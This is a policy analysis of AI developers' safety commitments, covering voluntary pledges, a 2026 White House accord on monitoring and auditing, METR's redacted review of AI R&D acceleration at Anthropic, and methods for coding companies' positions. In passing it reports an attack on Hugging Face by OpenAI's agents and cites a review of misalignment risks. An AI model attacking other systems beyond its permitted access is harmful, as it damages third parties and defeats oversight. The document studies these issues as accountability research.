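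OpenAI's consistency is harder to judge. The company did not fund Leading the Future, but Brockman, its president, was one of the group's biggest donors. The group's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. A month after the group announced that it would target Bores, OpenAI expressed support for the amended act. Strictly speaking, the donation is evidence only of what Brockman wants. But he also signed the September accord for OpenAI and co-wrote its November proposal for limits on superintelligence, so a committee could reasonably ask him whether he still supports the group's aims.

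Campaign advertisements are a poor guide to what donors want. Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Voters would not have learned from the advertisements that the donors objected to his AI bill.

### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and publishing reports on their limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

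Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they turned the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams into a question about whether the company named such a team and documented that it had enough resources or authority. They accepted only evidence that the company had published itself, such as research papers, policies and blog posts, not leaks or press reports. They read each company's main documents and used an AI search tool to find others, which they checked by hand.

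Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is weaker agreement than it sounds. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
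| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was about 53%, but scores varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images so that people can tell where they came from, but only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

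The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average score was 17%. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but that doesn't fit the scores it reports for each company.) Only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting threats from its own staff.

Companies earned points most easily for things they would probably have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. A high score is therefore not evidence that a commitment changed what the company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

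Companies can object that a missing document doesn't prove a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and still scored badly. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues accept this point, but they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on protecting weights. If Anthropic can disclose that it has an insider-threat program without helping thieves, other companies probably can too. The objection justifies keeping the details secret, but not leaving the public unsure whether a company has a program at all.

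Some scores are too generous. Several companies got full credit for marking AI-made audio and images because they didn't make models that produce any. The eight that did averaged 84%. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety organization, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

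### The Seoul commitments and Google's late model card

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more precise promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks below the thresholds.

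The commitment required signatories to publish a document by a deadline, so anyone could see who was late. Several had published nothing by the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework on 10 February, the day the summit opened, but the draft applied only to models the company had not yet begun to develop. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date, and published the final version in August.

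Google and its critics disagreed over what counts as a release. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, until 16 April, and that first card was only six pages long. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

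Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks. In April, one of its product directors had said that the March version was an "experimental" release and that Google would publish documentation when it made the model generally available.

Nobody outside Google can tell from this whether it tested the model properly. It may well have done so and been slow to write up the results. But Google chose to call the model "experimental" when the public could already use it, and the label didn't change the risks they faced. The Seoul text asks companies to be transparent but doesn't require them to publish documentation when they release a model. California's SB 53 does require a developer to publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model.

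### When companies rewrite their own policies

A developer can also stay in compliance with its safety policy by changing the policy. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the same revision, it removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under the policy, because it thought rules on how people use its products would address it better.

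Five months later, Google DeepMind did roughly the opposite and added harmful manipulation to the severe risks in its own framework. Both companies had similar technology in the same year, so new facts about AI can't fully explain why one dropped the subject and the other added it. The reasons each company gave are plausible, but they reflect a choice about priorities, so a lawmaker should ask each company why it set those priorities.

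Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it removed from its policy a 2023 promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now said it would delay development if it thought it was both leading the race and facing a significant risk of catastrophe. It also began to publish regular risk reports.

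Kaplan is right that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue. But Anthropic also had serious competitors in 2023, and it could have made the promise conditional on their behavior from the beginning. It had hoped, reasonably, that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits. Anyone who relied on the original promise was in effect relying on that happening.

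Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access is unilateral, like the 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic is more likely to keep this one because letting in evaluators is much less of a burden than stopping training, but lawmakers who want it to last should put it into law.

Anthropic has revised its policy again since February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to what the company may redact and how it reviews the reports. Changing a threshold can be an honest correction, because early thresholds were often guesses. The change is more suspicious if a model was about to cross the old threshold. A regulator can check for this by asking the company to assess its current models against both versions.

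### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

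*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four steps as layers of control. The accord gave no dates for them. The companies agreed on dates in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
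| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the findings | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord's text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

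By 6 December no deadline had passed, so no company had yet kept or broken a dated promise. The new dates will make the promises easier to check, since in January anyone will be able to ask all six companies to name their auditor. It will be harder to find out what the auditors did, because the schedule sets no date for finishing an audit and doesn't include publishing an audit report. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it almost nothing to examine and still meet the deadline.

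Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The chief executive of an auditing firm, in Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because the accord lets each company choose its own examiner.

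Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic had been working with METR, the outside evaluator, since before the accord, so hiring an auditor would change little there. SpaceX may have to change more, because a real monitoring team would be a noticeable addition if Devin Kim's count of three safety employees is right.

The day before the signing ceremony, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, and Altman said on television that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Delaying a product costs money, so the halt is better evidence of his intentions than his company's signature. But Duball relays a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face.

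Companies made more promises in December, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to ten principles for responsible development, named after Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Companies keep signing new commitments before anyone has checked the old ones, and a legislator might do more good by asking for a report on the 2023 commitments than by seeking new ones.

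### What METR found inside Anthropic

Most of the evidence so far comes from outside the companies. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what an evaluator with access to internal data can find, and how little of it the public may see.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. That figure matters because the company's own safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

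METR read a private version of the same report, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

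The public statement was literally true, like the film producer's answer about his Swiss bank account. Anthropic has a better defense than he did, because it seems to have believed that the real figure was below two. But it left out the doubt about that figure, which was what a regulator most needed to know with the threshold so close.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR did not think the previous report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion in February that the risk was very low, according to its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

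For the autumn assessment, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training, and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Most of Anthropic's employees could use such models, so METR's access fell short of an employee's. However, METR began its work a month before Amodei made his promise.

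Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the main analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

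The unreleased models were important to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. An outside audit limited to released products could therefore have missed the acceleration.

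Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Whether it had depends partly on definitions, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and the policy refers to overall progress. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which may be why the company was more forthcoming there than in its August report.

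The Associated Press contrasted the finding with Amodei's speeches. According to the summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier "despite" his calls to slow down. The contrast is real but somewhat unfair, because most of the acceleration came before Amodei's September essay and he had asked for a slowdown that all the leading companies would join. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has since announced will be a better test of whether it does what it says.

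The public can check only part of METR's work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if one fears a race, but a company protecting a commercial lead would also give it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

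METR's terms limited the damage. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see where the gaps are, which they can't do when a company leaves something out of its own report.

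A lighter review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, yet it redacted nothing. An evaluator who sees less has less that a company might want redacted, so an unredacted audit may mean only that the auditor had little access. A law on outside audits should therefore specify what the auditor can see as well as what the public can.

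Internal access can also correct a company's honest mistakes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed that a classifier, which filters dangerous material, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. During those months, a witness could have sworn in good faith that the safeguard was working. Developers are right that they may get no credit for complying in private, but they may also be unaware of their own failures.

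Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can ask for an outside review of the risk report but had not done so. He has also suggested that Congress subpoena the full METR assessment. A committee could read the redacted evidence in a closed session, so that someone other than Anthropic and METR could judge it without revealing it to rival developers.

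## How can the positions of different developers be compared?

A council that has collected letters, testimony and promises from several developers can still misread them when it compares them. Two companies may mean different things by "audit", a third may have said nothing about audits, and a fourth may have changed its mind since its last letter. Social scientists handle this by coding, which means assigning each statement a number according to written rules that someone else could apply.

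### Coding one provision at a time

The first step is to split the proposal into single provisions. "Outside audit" is too broad, because a developer may welcome a compulsory audit but oppose letting the auditor block a sale. If analysts give the whole clause a single score, this developer will look lukewarm, although it has two strong and opposite views.

The coders then collect every statement each developer has made on each provision and score each statement on a five-point scale. The examples here are invented.

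| Code | Meaning | What a developer might say about outside audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | Strong support | "We support this clause and would accept a stricter one." |
| +1 | General support | "Independent testing has an important role." |
| 0 | Mixed or neutral | "We see good arguments on both sides." |
| −1 | Mild opposition, or support on terms that would weaken the rule | "We support audits as long as they stay voluntary." |
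| −2 | Outright opposition | "The committee should delete this clause." |

The coders also record the date, source and speaker for each code, along with any condition the developer attached. The date matters because positions change. Sam Altman's call for licensing in 2023 might score +2 and his attack on government approval in 2025 might score −2. Averaging the two would give 0, the score for a neutral view, which he expressed on neither occasion. The speaker matters because an executive's personal post, a company's letter and a trade association's testimony may all differ.

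Two people should code every statement without seeing each other's scores, preferably with the company's name removed. They should report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose each coder gives +1 to 50% of the statements, −1 to 30% and 0 to 20%. By chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, of the statements. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (75 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa suits this scale better because it penalizes a disagreement between +2 and −2 more than one between +2 and +1.

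Low agreement usually means the rules are unclear or the statements are vague. The council can fix unclear rules by rewriting them and coding the statements again, and it should ask developers to clarify vague statements. Before publication, it should also send each developer the codes assigned to its statements, so that the company can point out a missed letter or a misreading.

### Three developers and four guardrails

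Suppose three invented developers have commented on four guardrails.

| Developer | Incident reporting | Outside audit | Liability | Pre-release approval | Average, leaving silence out | Average, counting silence as −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +2 | +1 | −2 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | +1 | silent | silent | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the council leaves silence out, C averages 0 and ranks above A. If it counts silence as mild opposition, C falls to −0.5 and ranks below A. C's statements are the same in both cases, so which company looks worst depends on how the council treats silence.

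Leaving silence out avoids attributing views to a company that it never stated, but it rewards a developer for keeping its objections to itself. Counting silence as opposition removes that reward, but it is unfair to a small company that had no time to write. C's real views on audits and liability could each be anywhere from −2 to +2, so its true average could be anywhere from −1 to +1. That range includes the averages of both A and B, so the council can't justify ranking C against either of them.

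The choice of weights can also change the ranking. The averages treat all four guardrails as equally important. If the council instead counts incident reporting three times, because it expects to pass that rule first, A, B and C tie at an average of 0.5, with C's silences left out.

Averaging also counts the step from −2 to −1 as equal to the step from 0 to +1. In practice, the first may be the difference between a lawsuit and a letter of complaint, while the second may only be a difference in tone.

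Reading down the columns is more useful than ranking the companies. All three developers support incident reporting and oppose approval. On liability, A is strongly opposed, B is neutral and C has not stated a position, so the council should ask C about it. A has the lowest average when silence is left out, but it is also the strongest supporter of incident reporting and might help to draft that rule. The averages show none of this, so a council that publishes a score should publish the full table with it. Readers can then choose their own weights and decide how to count silence.

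### How InfluenceMap scores companies on climate policy

InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, has used a scale like this since 2015 to score companies on climate policy. By September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a grid for each company, with rows for 13 topics, such as carbon taxes and renewable energy, and columns for seven kinds of source. The sources include company websites, social media, consultation responses, executives' statements, financial filings and press reports. Analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 to +2 and put it in the matching cell. Support with major conditions that would weaken a policy scores −1.

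The cells then combine into an overall score from 0 to 100. Consultation responses and executives' statements carry the most weight, and positions on specific policies count for more than general statements about the climate. Recent evidence also counts for more, and evidence older than five years drops out. A company therefore can't raise its score much by praising climate action on its website if it opposes a particular carbon tax in a letter to a ministry.

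InfluenceMap marks a cell "Not Scored" if it finds no evidence, and spreads that cell's weight over the other cells on the same topic, in effect leaving silence out of the score. But it publishes a separate measure of how actively a company engages, whichever side it takes. If that measure is below 5 out of 100, InfluenceMap gives no score for the company's own lobbying. In the worked example, this measure would show readers that C's average rests on two statements.

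InfluenceMap scores trade associations by the same method, then rates the link between each company and association from 1 to 10. The rating is higher if the company sits on the association's board and lower if it publicly disagrees with the association. Suppose a company has a link of strength 8 to an association that scores 30, and a link of strength 2 to one that scores 80. In a simplified calculation, its association score is (8 × 30 + 2 × 80) / 10, or 40. The real calculation also accounts for how powerful each association is. InfluenceMap shows this score beside the company's own, so readers can see whether the company is friendlier to regulation than the groups it belongs to.

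The method can produce high scores as well as low ones. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership reports that InfluenceMap ranked 70 companies and 30 associations based in the EU, and that the Corporate Leaders Groups scored highest among the associations, with 92. The institute hosts those groups, so it had a reason to publicize the result.

InfluenceMap's scores miss most private meetings because these leave no public record, though it obtains some private correspondence through freedom of information requests. It was still considering whether to add lobbying registers and paid advertising as sources. It also aims for scores that don't depend on the analyst, but its methodology includes no figure for how often two analysts agree.

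InfluenceMap measures companies against the findings of the UN's climate science panel and against government proposals that fit the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. AI regulation also has no comparable agreed target, and no settled body of findings on which guardrails would meet one. A council can code whether a developer supports the text of a bill, but the result doesn't measure how responsible the developer is, because a careful developer may score −2 for opposing a badly drafted bill.

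### Preference attainment: who got what they asked for

Researchers can also compare what a company requested in a consultation with what ended up in the law. Political scientists call this preference attainment. The comparison is simplest for provisions that contain a number. Suppose a bill gives developers 3 days to report an incident, a company asks for 15, and the final law allows 9. The gap between the company's request and the text shrank from 12 days to 6, so the company attained half of what it requested.

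For provisions without numbers, a researcher can score each request as granted, partly granted or refused. Of Anthropic's ten main requests on SB 1047, California's lawmakers granted three, partly granted three and refused four. If each partly granted request counts as half, Anthropic scored 45%, close to its chief executive's estimate of about half.

But those requests were not equally important to Anthropic. All four refusals concerned matters that its August letter listed as miscellaneous, and excluding them raises its score to 75%. That figure is too generous, because the letter listed only the remaining concerns, and some of the requests that lawmakers had already granted may have been just as minor. A fair figure is probably in between, and a researcher would need Anthropic's own ranking of its requests to find it.

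A high score doesn't prove that a company had influence, because lawmakers may have already agreed with it or changed the text because universities asked for the same thing. A company can also get everything it wanted and still score only 50%, for example if it asked for 15 days and got 9 but would have been content with 9 all along. Some requests fail no matter who makes them, because nobody can turn them into an enforceable legal duty.

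For these reasons, researchers often combine preference attainment with other evidence. In a master's thesis on the European Media Freedom Act, Ghodsy (2025) combines it with reputational analysis (asking informed people who had influence) and process tracing (following the steps by which a text changed). The same combination could help show who asked for each change in the EU's code of practice on AI.

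### Counting words

Hand coding is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to place documents on a scale automatically. Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published one of the best-known methods, Wordfish, in 2008. They designed it for party manifestos, but it also works on lobbying documents. It needs no hand-coded examples and uses only how often each word appears in each document.

For each word in each document, Wordfish estimates:

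log(expected count) = *a* + *b* + *c* × *p*

Here *a* reflects the document's length, *b* how common the word is overall, *c* how strongly the word separates one side from the other, and *p* the document's position. Wordfish finds the values that best fit the observed counts. Suppose *c* is 0.7 for the word "burden", and two equally long letters have positions of 1 and −1. The first letter should then contain "burden" about four times as often as the second, because *e* to the power of 0.7 × 2 is about 4.1.

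Heike Klüver tested this approach in 2009 on a European consultation about carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, and found that its results broadly agreed with hand coding. Everyone in that consultation was arguing about the same proposal, whereas developers' letters on AI are often about different things. If one developer writes mainly about copyright and another about biological weapons, Wordfish will place them far apart even if they agree on every clause.

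The method also doesn't distinguish "we support a shutdown requirement" from "we do not support a shutdown requirement", because their wording is nearly identical. It can roughly sort hundreds of submissions, but a council with letters from four developers would do better to read them.

### Coding with language models

Language models read whole sentences, so they avoid the problem with "not". *Stakeholder Suite* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant paragraphs in public debates, extracts the arguments and classifies each speaker's stance. A model then checks each argument against its source, which filters out unsupported claims effectively but can discard valid arguments in ambiguous contexts. This would be a serious fault when comparing AI developers, because companies often word their objections ambiguously on purpose. *Traceable by Design* (2026) presents a similar tool for EU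 consultations, designed to let users trace its results.

Whoever uses such a system should test it against a sample coded by hand and report more than overall accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 statements support a guardrail and 20 oppose it. A model that codes every statement as support is right 80% of the time but misses all 20 opposing statements. The council needs to know what share of the opposing statements the model found, and how often it mistook support for opposition or the reverse.

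There is also a conflict of interest, because the companies under study make most of the leading models. A council could run models from two or three developers and have a person read every statement on which the models disagree.

Models are much less suitable for filling gaps in the table. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that language models wrote on proposed US rules with comments from people and organizations. In the human comments, industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about an agency's legal authority and labor unions about safety. Procedure made up 60% of the models' claims but only 16% of the human ones. Claims from experience almost disappeared from the models' comments, at 0.8%. *DOCKET* attributes these differences to missing information, so better instructions would not remove them.

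A model has no access to what a company's compliance staff learned from the last audit. If a developer has said nothing about liability, a council that asks a model to guess the developer's position will probably get a generic answer. The council would learn more by asking the developer.

### What studies of AI consultations have found

In the consultations that preceded the EU's AI Act, every type of organization supported regulation in some form, but businesses favored laxer rules than other groups did. The difference was larger in countries with strong AI industries. Asking "Do you support regulation?" would therefore have revealed little about how the groups differed, as it did at Schumer's forum.

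*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent US study, examined the evidence commenters cited instead of the positions they took. The researchers collected 2,664 public comments on 40 potential AI regulations and used software to extract the formal citations and informal references. They were testing the common worry that companies know so much more about AI than regulators do that they can control what regulators learn. The results complicate the idea that public comments alone give companies that control.

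This is mildly encouraging for regulators who hold open consultations. But the study measures the evidence people supplied, and a regulator may still pay most attention to the largest companies. Companies can also influence a rule in meetings that produce no public comment. Based on the study, a council could usefully add a column to its own table for the evidence, if any, that a developer gave for each objection.

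Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and three other universities looked for influence outside formal consultations by analyzing news articles from around the time of large global AI events, according to Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found similarities with the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can reveal tactics that a consultation response never would. But journalists write more about companies and conflicts that interest them, so a developer that appears in few articles may just be better at avoiding attention.

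### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The closest thing to a regular survey of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. It sent the companies a questionnaire on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

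Five companies answered, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Answered the survey? | Grade for information sharing | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | B− | 2.01 |
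| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | D− | 0.33 |

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the previous edition, in December 2025, also had five respondents, out of eight companies. xAI had answered every survey since the first edition but stopped in 2026.

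The survey covered what companies do, and none of its sections dealt with which laws they would accept. Of its 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, 16 were about whistleblower policies, 6 about outside testing before release, 3 about the use of models inside the company, and 9 about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies could skip questions. The institute told companies it would publish their answers in full and asked them not to include anything confidential, so it could not have learned what a company would say only in private.

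Even so, the precise options produced some candid answers. On notifying governments, OpenAI chose the option that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. By then, California law already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. OpenAI said outside testers need its approval to publish findings from pre-release testing, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the final say over what their own safety reports include. A lawmaker drafting an audit rule can use these answers to see which freedoms the law would need to guarantee auditors.

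Some answers are hard to compare. The published questionnaire names older models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind and Z.ai also skipped the whistleblowing section by saying nothing had changed since the year before.

### How the Index treats silence

The Index has no fixed penalty for not answering its survey. Answering is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores. One possible reason is that more open companies are more willing to fill in a questionnaire. Their answers also give the experts more to credit. Answering doesn't guarantee a better grade for information sharing, since Z.ai answered and got the same D as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't.

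The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. C's silence in the worked example raises the same problem, but here readers can't see how each expert handled it. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed. Confidentiality may make experts more willing to give a powerful company a low grade, but the institute could publish a measure of agreement without naming anyone.

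The Index does record positions on particular laws, in a table that its staff compiled from public sources. Its entries show why each code needs a date, a speaker and a source. The table lists "No public stance" for OpenAI on California's SB 53, but elsewhere in the same document the institute relays reviewers' criticism of OpenAI for opposing the bill. A coder using the five-point scale would probably give OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom −1, because it asked the state to count European or federal agreements as compliance, which would weaken the state's own rule. The table also lists "No public stance" for Meta on SB 53, although Meta called the law a positive step after the governor signed it.

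The entries for Google and Meta on Illinois's SB 315 contain only the fact that a trade association to which both belong opposed the bill. The association's position is relevant, but a reader could easily mistake it for the companies' own. Scoring companies and associations separately, as InfluenceMap does, would have prevented this confusion.

### What critics of the Index say

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the grades are averages of expert judgments and not the result of an independent audit. The institute itself acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say, and that a company that discloses little may be hard to tell from one that does little. The June cutoff also left out the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened the following month and might have lowered OpenAI's grades.

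A single grade can also hide serious concerns. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that Anthropic ranked first overall even though reviewers had criticized its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know how the military used the company's system there. A reader who cares mainly about military use would learn little from Anthropic's 2.66 and would need to read the evidence on that indicator.

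The institute also has a stake in two of the indicators. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement it had promoted, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A developer could be careful and open and still disagree with that statement. These are only 2 of 37 indicators, and the experts could give them little weight. But a government running a similar survey would do better to leave its own campaigns out of the scoring, since companies would otherwise have a reason to claim to agree with it.

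To cover what the Index leaves out, a government could also send every developer the same list of provisions, ask for a position and a reason on each, and include a box for "we have not decided". A ticked box is easier to interpret than a blank, and the council can date it and follow it up.

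## How much weight should a developer's warning about costs and harms carry?

A developer usually knows more than a regulator about how a guardrail would affect its own business, but often knows no more than anyone else about how it would affect the country. The table lists developers' most common warnings and how a regulator could check each one.

| Warning | What the developer knows that the regulator doesn't | How to check it |
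| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance will cost too much | Staff hours, salaries, and how much of the work it already does | Time records and budgets for similar duties in California or the EU |
| Releases will be late | Its release schedule and how long its own tests take | Dated test and release records for recent models, then a trial audit |
| China will catch up | How many weeks it expects to lose | The same records, plus independent measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models |
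| State rules will conflict | Which duties its lawyers can't reconcile | A clause-by-clause comparison that names two incompatible duties |
| Trade secrets will leak | Which methods are secret and what they are worth | The document itself, read in confidence, with a reason for each proposed redaction |
| Disclosure will help attackers | Where its defenses are weak | A trial in which one hired team of hackers gets the disclosure and another doesn't |

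An audit delays a release only if the developer has to wait for it. If the developer's own tests take six weeks and the audit takes four, running them at the same time adds no delay, but starting the audit after the tests end adds four weeks.

Developers have the least private knowledge about China, since intelligence agencies probably know more about Chinese laboratories than developers do. How much an audit threatens the American lead also depends on whether the developer keeps working on its next model during the audit. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each audit takes four weeks. If work on the next model continues, the lead shrinks once, to about five months. If every audit also delays the next model, the lead is almost gone after six releases.

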